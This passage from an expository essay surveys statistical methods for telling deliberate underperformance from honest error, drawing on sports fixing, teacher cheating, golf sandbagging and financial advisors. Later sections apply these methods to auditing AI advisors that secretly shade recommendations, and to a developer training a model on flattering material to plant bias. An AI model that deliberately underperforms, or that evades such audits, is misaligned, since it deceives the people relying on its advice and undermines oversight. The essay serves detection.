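Bookmakers may also set spreads too high because the public likes to bet on favourites, which is Borghesi's own explanation. Two findings offer some support. *Totals Markets as Evidence Against Widespread Point Shaving* (Borghesi, Paul and Weinbach, 2010) found a similar asymmetry in bets on the combined score, where gamblers prefer to bet on high scores and bookmakers raise their forecasts to take advantage. *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) cites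 an earlier finding by Paul and Weinbach that betting on heavy underdogs could be profitable.

When Berkowitz and colleagues took half a point off every spread, the gap fell to 2.28 points. They thought this correction was too large, because favourites as a whole then covered too often. The average margin of strong favourites was also within about 0.01 points of the original spread. Still, half a point is small compared with the ten or so points by which individual margins typically differ from the spread, and this shift removed more than half of the apparent evidence of corruption.

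Berkowitz and colleagues also tried to avoid the symmetry assumption by using bets on which team will win, whatever the score. The odds on these bets imply a probability that the favourite wins. If half of favourites fail to cover, subtracting 50% from this probability gives the share that should win without covering. For strong favourites, this share was 41.96%, or 43.19% after correcting for a known bias in the odds. The actual share was 44.79%, an excess of 2.83 or 1.60 percentage points. The original excess was 5.48 points, so they concluded that the odds explained about half of it, or more than two-thirds with the correction.

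But the numbers are not comparable, because each game moved by shaving counts twice in Wolfers's gap and only once in the new excess. By Wolfers's reasoning, an excess of 2.83 points would still mean nearly 6% of strong favourites were shaving, and 1.60 would mean about 3%. With a standard error of about one point, the smaller excess is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with Wolfers's 6% as well as with no shaving, so this test does little to settle the dispute.

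The half-time betting data are more helpful. Bettors can anticipate that a team will protect its lead but should not be able to anticipate a secret bribe. In 2,842 games, the strong favourite was ahead at half-time but had not yet covered the spread. The half-time forecasts implied a win without covering in 50.91% of these games, and 50.07% ended that way. The close match is only rough support for the innocent explanation, because each forecast is a single number and results scatter around it.

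Diemer and Leeds once thought that signs of corruption remained. In *Point Shaving in NCAA Basketball* (2010), they found that the evidence of shaving grew with the incentive to shave and was not significant in post-season games. In *Failing to Cover* (2013), they reported that outcomes clustered on both sides of where honest games should centre, which would fit favourites winning by too little and underdogs losing by too much. The effect disappeared in the national championship tournament, where more people are watching.

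The tournament result is the best remaining evidence for corruption because it links the pattern to opportunity and motive. But honest coaches may also manage a lead differently in a tournament, since one defeat eliminates their team. There are also far fewer tournament games, which makes any real pattern harder to detect.

In a 2022 paper, Diemer and Leeds reported a similar pattern in 26,739 NBA games and attributed Wolfers's results to normal behaviour. They suggested that underdogs who cannot win may still try to beat the spread as a "moral victory", and that the risks underdogs take to do so would produce both narrow defeats and blow-outs. They left this explanation for others to test.

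None of this shows that point shaving is rare. *Point-Shaving and Policy Failure* (UNC School of Law, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment in January 2026 over an alleged college basketball conspiracy. Wolfers's test could not detect small-scale shaving even with a perfect benchmark. If 1% of strong favourites shaved, the gap would widen by about one percentage point, which is roughly one standard error in the six seasons that Berkowitz and colleagues studied. More seasons would reduce the standard error but would not correct the symmetry assumption.

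The supplier example also assumes symmetry. An advisor that makes 95 errors for the favoured supplier and 45 against it looks biased only if an honest advisor's errors would split evenly. But suppose the favoured supplier is more reliable, and a missed delivery would cost the company far more than a slightly high price. An honest advisor would then choose that supplier whenever the decision was close, so most of its errors would favour that supplier.

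## Comparing performance when the incentive changes

An incentive comparison contrasts an agent's decisions when it has a motive to deliberately underperform with its decisions when it has none. The agent's results without the motive stand in for honest results, whereas economists studying point shaving had to work out what honest teams' margins would look like.

Suppose an advisor is right with probability p₀ on contracts where it has no stake. On contracts where it has one, it would be right with probability p₁ if it tried, but it secretly reverses a share s of its recommendations. The gap between its two success rates is then

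(p₀ − p₁) + s(2p₁ − 1).

The term s(2p₁ − 1) is the accuracy lost to shading, and p₀ − p₁ is the difference in difficulty. An advisor that is right 90% of the time without a stake and 86% of the time with one could therefore be shading, or it could be honest and facing harder contracts.

The comparison rules out any explanation that applies equally to all the agent's decisions, such as limited ability or general carelessness. It does not rule out explanations that vary with the motive, such as harder decisions or greater effort when more is at stake. Sincere bias also remains possible if the auditor only compares contracts on which the favoured supplier bids with contracts on which it does not. Sincere bias becomes less plausible if the supplier stays the same and the motive changes. For example, an advisor that stops favouring a supplier in the week its commission ends probably did not sincerely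 believe that the supplier was better.

### Sumo wrestlers who need an eighth win

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) studied almost every top-level sumo bout in Japan between January 1989 and January 2000, about 32,000 bouts. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and one who wins at least eight is sure to rise in the rankings. The eighth win is worth about 11 places, and any other win about three. Duggan and Levitt estimated that one place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose, and both can profit if the opponent loses on purpose.

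Of all wrestlers, 12.2% finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight. If every bout were a coin toss, each figure would be 19.6%. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers on the edge of an eighth win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even compared with other bouts between the same two men. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 points on day 13 and 5 points on day 12, and was indistinguishable from zero on day 11.

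Fixing a bout turns an even chance into a certain win, which adds 50 percentage points to the win rate. If fixing explained all of an average excess of 25 points, half of these last-day bouts would have been fixed.

But a wrestler who badly needs to win will also try harder. Duggan and Levitt's best evidence against this explanation comes from the next time the same two wrestlers met. The wrestler who had won on the edge now lost about 10 percentage points more often than in the meetings before and after. Wrestlers who had lost on the edge did not do worse in the next meeting. Trying harder in one match doesn't explain losing more often in the next match against the same opponent, but repaying a favour does. These extra losses offset only about two-thirds of the excess wins, so Duggan and Levitt suspected that money also changed hands, though they had no evidence of it.

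The excess also vanished in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of fixing. With only three tournaments, the size of the fall is uncertain (15 to 19 points, with a standard error of 7 or 8), but effort can't easily explain why the excess fell, since a wrestler needs his eighth win just as much when reporters are watching. The excess vanished too when the opponent was in the running for a prize, but this is weaker evidence because such an opponent would also try harder.

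Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as clean. When both men in a bout were on the corrupt list, the one on the edge of a winning record won 26 percentage points more often than he otherwise would against the same opponent. Bouts involving a wrestler from the clean list showed no significant excess of wins. Because the lists came from insiders, they are a partly independent check, although the two men may have drawn on some of the same suspicious results.

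Duggan and Levitt also considered whether opponents lost on purpose out of kindness, and thought it unlikely because a loss cost roughly $10,000. Kindness would be a defence against a charge of corruption, but losing on purpose would still be shading.

In February 2011, police investigating illegal gambling on baseball found text messages on wrestlers' phones that proved sumo matches had been fixed, which the Japan Sumo Association had denied for years. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, report that the association cancelled its spring tournament and sanctioned 23 people, telling most of them to retire. They used the scandal to test the statistical pattern, concentrating on wrestlers below the top ranks, for whom the eighth win matters most.

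Hori and Iwamoto first repeated the earlier analysis and found a last-day excess for these wrestlers of 27 points between 1989 and 2000, and 11 points between 2000 and the scandal. Dietl, Lang and Werner (2008), in *Corruption in Professional Sumo*, had already noticed a decline after January 2000 and a revival between 2003 and 2006. They linked both changes to the promotion system, in which the eighth win lost its special value and then regained it over the same years. Hori and Iwamoto doubt that its value changed so much.

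Hori and Iwamoto also compared wrestlers the association punished with those it did not. Over the last three days of tournaments between 2000 and the scandal, a wrestler on the edge won about 20 percentage points more often than expected if both men were later punished, 12 points if one was, and 4.5 points if neither was. On average, the association had identified the right group. The smaller excess among unpunished wrestlers suggests that it missed some of those involved, but Hori and Iwamoto stress that an average cannot justify punishing any particular wrestler.

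After the scandal they could no longer detect any fixing, and they take this as further proof that the earlier pattern was not due to effort. But their data for this period cover only eight tournaments. The last-day excess was 6.8 points with a standard error of 7.4, which is consistent with an end to fixing but also with fixing at the previous decade's rate.

Lower-division wrestlers offer a better test of the effort explanation. They fight seven bouts and need four wins, and the fourth win is worth much more than the others. Yet those on the edge of a fourth win won no more often than expected. Hori and Iwamoto point out that these wrestlers have little money to buy a win and little chance to return the favour, since they are unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament. They could still have tried harder, so some sign of extra effort ought to have appeared, although the smaller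 amount of money at stake may explain part of the difference.

The text messages confirmed that fixing existed and involved the kind of wrestler the statistics had implicated. The messages date from a decade after Duggan and Levitt's data end, so they cannot confirm that half of the last-day bouts in the 1990s were fixed.

### Teachers who altered their pupils' answers

Teachers who change pupils' answers make performance look better than it is, which is the reverse of shading. Investigators still have to rule out an innocent explanation, because a large gain in scores may also come from good teaching. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used two indicators to look for cheating in the Chicago public schools, based on the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to each test question between 1993 and 2000.

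One indicator was a gain that did not last. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, but they lose the benefit of altered answers as soon as someone else marks their test. Jacob and Levitt ranked classrooms by their average gain and gave each a score of

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²,

where a rank of 1 is the largest gain and 0 the smallest. A classroom scores highly if its pupils leap ahead one year and stall the next.

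The other indicator was a suspicious pattern of answers. It combined four measures, including how unlikely a block of pupils was to give identical answers to consecutive questions, and how often pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Either indicator can be high by chance. Across most classrooms the two were almost unrelated, but among those with the most suspicious answers, the share with short-lived gains rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt assumed that the weak relationship in the middle of the range would have continued to the top if nobody had cheated, and counted the classrooms in excess of that prediction as cheating. They estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one test each year, depending on where they set the cut-offs.

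They tested the method on classrooms where they knew whether anyone had cheated. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classrooms, it found no cheating. When they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught only 4% of cases. Altering six answers for half the class raised this to somewhat under 60%. They also simulated excellent teachers who produced the same gains honestly, and the method wrongly flagged 2% of them. So the method rarely flagged honest teachers, but it missed most of the modest cheating, the kind that most resembles shading.

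The incentive comparison used two policies that Chicago introduced in 1996. The city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed to meet minimum scores. Both policies put pressure on weak classrooms and hardly affected strong ones. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, from an overall rate of 1.1%. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Another event in Chicago's schools in 1996 could explain this pattern only if it affected weak classrooms alone.

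The evidence up to this point was indirect. In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the Chicago schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for the monitored retest mentioned earlier, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the spring test, specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets. The sample included 76 suspect classrooms, four of them chosen because of anonymous tips.

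The other 41 classrooms were controls. Jacob and Levitt chose 24 of them at random, because pupils knew that the retest did not count and scores might have fallen everywhere through lack of effort. They included the other 17, which had large gains but unremarkable answers, because scores in classrooms with exceptional gains might have fallen if those gains were partly luck. The table shows how average scores changed between the spring test and the retest, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

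| Classrooms | Change in reading | Change in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | −2.3 | −2.3 |

In reading, classrooms with large but apparently honest gains kept them on average, while the most suspicious classrooms lost more than half of theirs. More than 80% of the most suspicious classrooms fell by more than 7 points, but none in the honest-gains group did. The school system investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest falls. As far as Jacob and Levitt knew, the school system had disciplined staff for cheating on this test only once in the previous decade.

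Few studies of hidden misconduct have a check of this kind. The retest showed that the flagged scores were inflated, and it did so without relying on any of the assumptions used to flag them. It could not show whether a teacher, a principal or a test coordinator had changed the answers. It also did not confirm the estimate of 3.4% to 5.6%, because most of the retested classrooms were extreme cases.

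The retest also exposed a weakness in the method. Jacob and Levitt had given their four measures of suspicious answers equal weight because they could not know which was best. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong turned out to be by far the best predictor of a fall in scores. Blocks of identical answers were a poor predictor, even though they look incriminating.

### Golfers who score badly when it costs them nothing

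A golf handicap is an allowance of strokes, based on a player's recent scores, that lets weaker players compete with stronger ones. Golfers call it sandbagging when a player deliberately plays badly in casual rounds, where they lose nothing by it, to get a larger allowance for a tournament with prizes.

Knuth, Scheid and Engel (1994), in *Outlier identification procedure for reduction of handicaps*, describe how the United States Golf Association (USGA) dealt with inflated handicaps. They calculated how often an honest player would beat his handicap by a given margin. For a player with a handicap of 15, for example, the chance that his best two scores in 20 rounds would beat it by six and eight strokes was 1 in 7,249. If his handicap had been 12, the same two scores would have beaten it by only three and five strokes, and the chance would have been 1 in 258. A club that regarded 1 in 258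 as the limit of believable luck would therefore cut his handicap by three strokes.

The USGA introduced a simplified version of this in 1991. It applied to players with at least two tournament scores that beat their handicap by three strokes or more. The new handicap was the average of the player's two best tournament results, adjusted for the difficulty of the course, plus an allowance for luck. For example, if a player with a handicap of 17.6 had three tournament scores, and the best two were equivalent to 9.9 and 10.8, his new handicap would be their average, 10.35, plus an allowance of 3.5, or 13.9 after rounding. The allowance rose from 3.0 for two tournament scores to 6.5 for 40 or more, because someone who plays more often has more chances of an exceptional round.

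The research team aimed for a false positive rate of about 1 in 200, and thought that a limit of 1 in 50 would penalise many honest players. Knuth and colleagues put the final rate at between 1 in 400 and 1 in 200, depending on the player's standard. The rule cut the handicaps of about 16,000 golfers out of 3.4 million, or 0.47%. If all 3.4 million were honest and had played enough tournaments to qualify for the test, the rule would have cut between 8,500 and 17,000 handicaps by chance. Many presumably played few tournaments or none, so the rule probably caught some real sandbaggers, but the total does not prove it. In a survey of 7,200 clubs, 92% approved of the rule and thought it identified the right golfers, which is encouraging but only the clubs' impression.

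A single exceptional round is even weaker evidence. The USGA's *Appendix E Score Frequency and Probability Table*, based on more than 7.3 million scores, gives the example of a player with a handicap of 10.5 who beats it by 7.1 strokes. Players of that standard do this about once in 535 rounds, so it would happen nearly 1,900 times in a million honest rounds.

Mistakes matter less in golf because a handicap cut is not an accusation. The rule treats an honest player who plays better under pressure the same as a cheat. Radner's review strategy similarly penalises both bad luck and shirking. Under the USGA's former rules, a club committee could also cancel a cut, for example if the player had since been injured.

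The current golf handicap rule no longer compares casual and tournament play. According to *Exceptional Score Reduction*, a guide from the MGA, a golf association, any score at least seven strokes better than the player's handicap lowers that handicap by one stroke, or by two if the margin is ten or more. This catches exceptional rounds in both kinds of play, but it would miss a sandbagger who wins by beating his handicap by five strokes every time.

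England Golf, the sport's national governing body, still uses an incentive comparison to vet entrants to its elite amateur championships. National Club Golfer reports that England Golf checks entrants with more than four non-competition scores in their last 20, and refuses entry if their competition and non-competition results differ by more than two strokes. This rule is strict enough to exclude some honest golfers. If an honest golfer's scores typically vary by three strokes from round to round and he has ten of each kind, luck alone will make his competition average more than two strokes better about 7% of the time, and more than two strokes worse equally often.

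### What the method requires of any agent

An auditor has to know when the advisor has a motive to underperform. In sumo, anyone can see who needs an eighth win because rankings and results are public, but an advisor's interests may be private. Suppose an advisor deliberately lowers its accuracy by four percentage points when it has a stake, but it has a stake in only half the contracts the auditor marked as suspect. The accuracy gap between the suspect contracts and the rest shrinks to two points, and the auditor needs about four times as many contracts to detect it.

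The motive also has to change while the agent stays the same. If an advisor has always received commission from one supplier, the auditor can only compare it with other advisors, which may be better or worse at the job. Frequent changes are more useful than a single one. A wrestler may badly need a win in one tournament and not in the next, so a coincidence would have to recur many times to produce the same pattern. Chicago changed its policy only once, so the contrast between weak and strong classrooms was very important.

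Finally, the advisor's motive to underperform must be unrelated to how difficult the cases are, or the auditor must be able to measure the difference in difficulty. Other advisors with no stake in the same contracts can help measure it. If the suspected advisor's accuracy falls by four points when the favoured supplier bids, and theirs falls by three, only one point is left to explain.

Random assignment is better where it is possible. The company could hide the bidders' names on half the contracts, chosen at random. The two halves would then be equally hard on average, and the advisor could not favour a supplier it did not recognise. Researchers can do something similar with an AI model by changing details of a prompt that should not affect the answer. But a supplier's name can be relevant, for example if that supplier often delivers late. An honest advisor would then do worse when the names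 were hidden. A shading advisor's use of the same information could offset its losses from favouring a supplier when the names were visible, and the auditor would then find no gap between the two halves.

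## Human advisors: conflicted advice or mistaken belief

An estate agent earns a commission on every house she sells for a client, so an auditor cannot compare those sales with client sales on which she had nothing to gain. Many other paid advisors also have a constant motive to shade their advice. But advisors also buy and sell for themselves, so an auditor can compare what they do for clients with what they do with their own money. This is called an own-account comparison.

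The comparison bears on intent because people who sincerely hold a mistaken belief should act on it in their own affairs. Suppose the advisor that made 95 errors for the favoured supplier and 45 against it in 1,000 contracts also made 200 similar purchases for its own business, with 19 errors in the supplier's favour and nine against. That result is about 30 times as probable if the advisor sincerely overrates the supplier as if it judges the suppliers fairly when its own money is at risk. Ten errors each way would be about 17 times as probable if the advisor judges fairly with its own money, which would suggest that it was shading its advice.

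These ratios assume that the advisor has the same financial goals as the client and takes as much care with the client's money as with its own. An advisor that is merely lazy with clients' money would also do better on its own account.

### Estate agents who wait for a better offer

In the United States, a seller's agent has typically kept about 1.5% of the sale price, after sharing a 6% commission with the buyer's agent and both agents' firms. If waiting for another offer would raise the price by $10,000, the agent would gain only about $150 and would have to keep showing the house. This gives her a reason to persuade the client to accept a low offer quickly. When she sells her own house, she keeps the whole increase.

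Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared real estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes. They used data on nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs. In more than 3,000 of these, the agent owned the home. After adjusting for the houses' recorded features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Han and Hong (2014) cite a 2005 study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern.

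Agents may get higher prices for their own houses because those houses are better, or because agents know which repairs buyers will pay for, though it is less obvious why a better house should take longer to sell. The longer wait could also have an innocent explanation, because a client about to start a job in another city may prefer a quick sale. But on a $300,000 house, the 3.7% price difference is $11,100. If the extra 9.5 days accounted for all of it, clients would have to value speed at nearly $1,200 a day to be content with the lower price.

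Levitt and Syverson also found larger distortions where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients. Impatient clients alone would not explain that pattern. But the comparison doesn't show whether agents misled clients about the market or put less work into the sale.

It also cannot identify particular agents. If individual sale prices typically differ by 10% from what a house's features predict, an agent would have to sell about 30 of her own homes before a 3.7% gap reached two standard errors.

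### Visitors with scripted portfolios

Sales records do not show what an advisor said. A client who owns an expensive fund may have bought it against the advisor's recommendation. In an audit study, researchers avoid this problem by sending trained visitors who pose as clients and follow a script.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, gave such visitors different investment portfolios to show to financial advisors. Some portfolios reflected a habit of buying whatever has recently gone up, which advisors who earn commissions on trades have an interest in encouraging. Others ran counter to the advisors' interests because they held shares in the visitor's employer or low-fee index funds, which track the market.

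The advisors encouraged visitors to chase returns. They also recommended actively managed funds, whose managers charge higher fees for trying to beat the market, even to visitors who already had low-cost, well-diversified portfolios. The researchers had written the visitors' scripts, so they could rule out that the visitors had asked for this advice.

The audit shows that the advice was costly to clients and profitable to advisors, but it doesn't establish whether the advisors knew the advice was bad. An advisor who sincerely believes that skilled managers beat the market would also tell a client to give up index funds.

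An audit can come closer to showing what an advisor knew if it varies how much the client appears to know. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) describe an experiment they ran with colleagues on 348 taxi rides in Athens. Three undercover passengers took separate taxis along the same route at almost the same time. The first gave the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The second added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English.

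Drivers took both kinds of outsider on longer detours than they took apparent locals. The detours came to about 5% of the distance, or 650 metres on an average trip of 13 kilometres, and cost less than one euro. Few outsiders would notice, and those who did might blame the traffic. Ignorance of the streets does not explain the difference, since drivers should get lost just as often with locals.

The drivers took Greek visitors on about as many detours as they took foreigners, but they overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greeks on only 6%. Taxi fares are the same throughout Greece, so Greek visitors would know the tariff without knowing the roads. The drivers' behaviour matched what each passenger could check. But the researchers could not say whether any particular detour was deliberate because, as far as they could tell, no driver carried more than one of the passengers.

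### Financial advisors who followed their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) uses data from two large Canadian firms, including the trading records of 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013 and the personal portfolios of 3,276 of their advisors. The advisors earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests first. If commissions explained their expensive recommendations, the advisors would be expected to buy cheaper investments for themselves.

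| Average | Clients | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investments in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly expense ratio of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Past-year performance of funds bought (percentile) | 60th | 63rd |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary taxable accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return relative to benchmark, after fees and rebates | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The advisors made the same costly choices as their clients, and in several respects slightly worse ones. When an advisor bought a new fund, there was a 45% chance that at least one of the advisor's clients bought it for the first time in the same month, compared with at most 4% for the clients of a randomly chosen other advisor.

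When experts know something their customers don't, their own purchases can reveal it. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists and chefs tended to choose cheaper store brands over national brands.

About three-quarters of the clients' fund purchases were of funds that their advisor neither bought nor held at the time, so advisors could still have given bad advice on these. An advisor who was shading would recommend the worst funds here and keep better ones for himself. But the funds that only the advisors bought ranked about three percentiles higher in fees within their class than those that only the clients bought. Clients who reported more financial knowledge also paid higher fees than those who reported little, whereas the Athens drivers took advantage of the passengers who knew least.

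The advisors do not seem to have bought expensive funds just to persuade clients to do the same. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if the advisor disclosed it, though some advisors may have done so. Linnainmaa and colleagues therefore looked at more than 400 advisors who had stopped advising, nearly 90% of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. Compared with other funds of the same type, their funds were as expensive as before, and their yearly turnover rose from 35% to 53%. The advisors would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. Someone who bought bad funds only to persuade clients would have no reason to add worse ones that the clients did not own.

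A harder problem is that advisors received commissions on their own purchases, which made expensive funds cheaper for them than for clients. Comparing advisors' accounts with clients' accounts therefore does not entirely remove the commission motive. But commissions cannot be the whole explanation, because the advisors' investments also returned about 0.55 percentage points a year less than the clients' before any fees.

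The averages could also hide a dishonest minority. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that eliminating conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. If advisors responsible for 5% of clients' money lowered returns by that much through shading, the average gap between clients and advisors would widen by only 0.05 points. The study's estimates of the gap range from −0.05 to 0.21 points depending on the method, so it could not have detected a minority of that size. An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reported that advisors sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, although most invested like their clients.

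Linnainmaa and colleagues are also cautious about ruling out conflicts of interest. They note that an advisory firm could respond to bad incentives by hiring people who will give "sincere, but expensive, advice". They doubt that this happened at the two firms they studied, where advisors worked as franchisees and the firms did little to screen them beyond checking their licences. Another firm, however, could profit from conflicted advice without employing anyone who knew the advice was bad.

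In the audit study, Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisors recommended what paid them best. The Canadian advisors recommended much the same investments and lost their own money on them, so sincere belief in active management is a serious explanation for both sets of recommendations. Banning commissions would remove the conflict of interest, but it would not change the mind of an advisor who already invests their own money in active management.

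### Bankers who bought homes before the crash

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. In emails disclosed in later lawsuits, some of the people involved called these securities garbage, which suggested that Wall Street had knowingly sold bad investments. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at what such people did with their own homes to test whether they had expected house prices to collapse.

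"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property transactions of 400 mid-level managers, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans. It compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and had also received large bonuses, but had less reason to know about mortgages.

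Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. That year they made 12.1 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The managers also bought more than either group in 2004 and 2006, though their lead over the analysts was much smaller. From 2000 to 2010, their property investments performed significantly worse than those of both groups.

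People also buy houses to live in, and the managers were getting richer. Among those who bought homes, average income was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. A manager might have expected prices to fall and still bought a home because he wanted to use it. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the managers had been more cautious relative to their incomes, and found little sign of it, though the income data were noisy. The managers also sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

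A null result is informative only if the test could have detected knowledge. A 2012 draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* offers some reassurance that its test could, because it found that property lawyers did better in their own home transactions than the securitisation managers. The lawyers' knowledge of the market may have helped them, although the two groups differ in other ways.

The managers' homes were also different assets from the products they sold. A banker could know that a particular bundle of loans to risky borrowers was worthless and still think his own house in Connecticut was a good investment. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that bankers widely expected a general crash, but much weaker evidence about whether they knew that particular securities were bad. It cannot explain how the emails fit with the house purchases, though the two may not conflict.

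Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that bad incentives may have distorted the managers' beliefs. People whose bonuses depend on rising house prices may come to believe that prices will keep rising. They would then buy homes in good faith, and an own-account comparison would correctly classify their mistake as sincere even though the incentive had caused it.

Griffin and Kruger warn that forensic finance may suffer from a publication bias towards shocking findings. Studies that found advisors to be sincerely wrong are less exciting than evidence of fraud, so they may be published less often than they should be.

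### Analysts who make two statements about one company

Stock analysts publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and usually earnings forecasts too. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) used both to separate deliberate distortion from sincere optimism without seeing the analysts' own investments.

An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both the recommendation and the earnings forecast. An analyst who wants to promote the shares needs an enthusiastic recommendation but may prefer a modest forecast, because the company will soon report its actual earnings, which would expose an inflated forecast, and because its managers like forecasts they can beat. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore treated an overly positive recommendation combined with a less optimistic forecast as a sign of strategic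 distortion. They concluded that such distortion was common and was related to measures of conflict between analysts' incentives and investors' interests. For example, an analyst's bank may have been paid to sell the company's shares to the public.

The method allows for both strategic analysts and sincerely optimistic ones. But an honest analyst may also combine a "buy" with a low forecast. Whether shares are worth buying depends on their price and the company's distant future, whereas the forecast may cover only the next quarter or year. A young company may have poor earnings now and excellent prospects. Banks often sell shares for such companies, so an innocent mismatch could be more common where the conflict of interest is greatest. Comparing analysts who cover the same company at the same time would remove most of this difference.

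The forecast may not be what the analyst believes either. If the analyst lowered it to please the company's managers, both statements are distorted, in opposite directions. The mismatch can then reveal a motive, but neither statement provides an honest opinion to use as a benchmark.

### What could replace the own account for an AI system

A human advisor's own account is informative because researchers can safely assume that the advisor would rather not lose money. An AI system has no savings or house, and giving it money to invest would not solve the problem. If it also used that money to buy from the favoured supplier, it might have sincerely overrated the supplier, or it might have wanted the supplier to win and not cared about the money. A bad choice is evidence of sincerity only if the advisor loses something it values by making it, and nobody may know what an AI system values.

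One possible substitute is the choices a system makes in its own work. An AI agent that writes software has to choose components for its programs, and a client might ask the same system which components to buy. If it consistently avoided a component in its own work but recommended it to clients with the same needs, it would resemble the estate agent who waits for a better offer on her own house. The auditor would have to assume that the system chose components to make its own programs work, and would miss a system that promoted the same component in both its programs and its advice.

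The Athens taxi experiment suggests another substitute, which does not require the system to own or want anything in particular. An auditor could present the same contract to an AI advisor as a question from a purchasing expert or from a novice. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite similar evidence from medicine, where the likelihood of a caesarean delivery depends on whether the mother has a doctor or a lawyer in the family. An honest advisor might explain its choice more simply to a novice, but it should not choose a different supplier if the company's needs are the same. Because an auditor can repeat the same case many times with one AI model, a gap between the choices given to experts and novices could implicate that model, whereas the taxi experiment could implicate only drivers in general. The test would miss an advisor that shades its advice equally for both groups.

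An auditor could also compare two statements from the advisor, as with the analysts. The company might ask for a recommendation in one conversation and for forecasts of price, delivery time and defects in another. If the advisor recommends the favoured supplier but forecasts that its rival will be better on all three, the inconsistency needs an explanation. If it skews the forecasts too, the company can check them against what happens. If it predicts that 94% of the supplier's deliveries will arrive on time and only 88% of 400 deliveries do, the difference is nearly four standard errors. This would establish that the forecasts were too favourable, but an advisor that sincerely overrated the supplier would make the same mistake in both conversations.

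All three substitutes would also miss the case that Linnainmaa and colleagues raise, in which firms hire sincere believers. A developer with an interest in the favoured supplier could train a model on flattering material about it until the model overrated the supplier in its own work, in its advice to experts and novices alike, and in every forecast. The model would be giving the best advice it could, so it would not be shading. Evidence of intent would have to come from how the developer chose the training material.

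## Betting markets and sports integrity units

A player who underperforms for a bribe may never bet himself, but whoever bribed him has to bet to profit. Those bets can leave a market signal, a price or betting pattern suggesting that someone is trading on knowledge of a hidden act. The signal does not depend on how badly the player performs or on whether the fix succeeds.

### What the odds should have been

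Bookmakers take bets throughout a match and change their odds as it unfolds. *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) describes how monitors compare these live odds with a forecasting model's predictions and become suspicious when the two diverge.

Suppose two football teams usually score 2.7 goals between them in 90 minutes, or 0.03 a minute. With m minutes left, a simple model puts the probability of at least one more goal at

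1 − e^(−0.03m).

With 15 minutes left, the probability of another goal is 36%, so the fair odds are about 2.76, meaning that a winning $1 bet returns $2.76 including the stake. If nobody scores in the next five minutes, the probability falls to 26% and the odds should lengthen to about 3.86.

Now suppose heavy betting on another goal shortens the odds to 1.60 with 15 minutes left, which implies a probability of about 62%. The bookmaker's profit margin explains a little of the difference, but the teams would have to score at more than twice their usual rate to explain the rest.

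A late goal would be weak evidence of a fix. Honest teams would score one 36% of the time, so even if the fix made a goal certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.8. The odds could be much stronger evidence. If they diverged this far in one honest match in 1,000 and in half of all fixed matches, the likelihood ratio would be 500. Those two rates are illustrative, and monitors rarely learn the real ones because they rarely find out for certain which matches were fixed.

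In *Forensic Sports Analytics*, Rodenberg and Feustel (2014) studied tennis and concluded that a large, irrational pre-match move away from the price predicted by a model indicates a fix.

### From automated alert to human review

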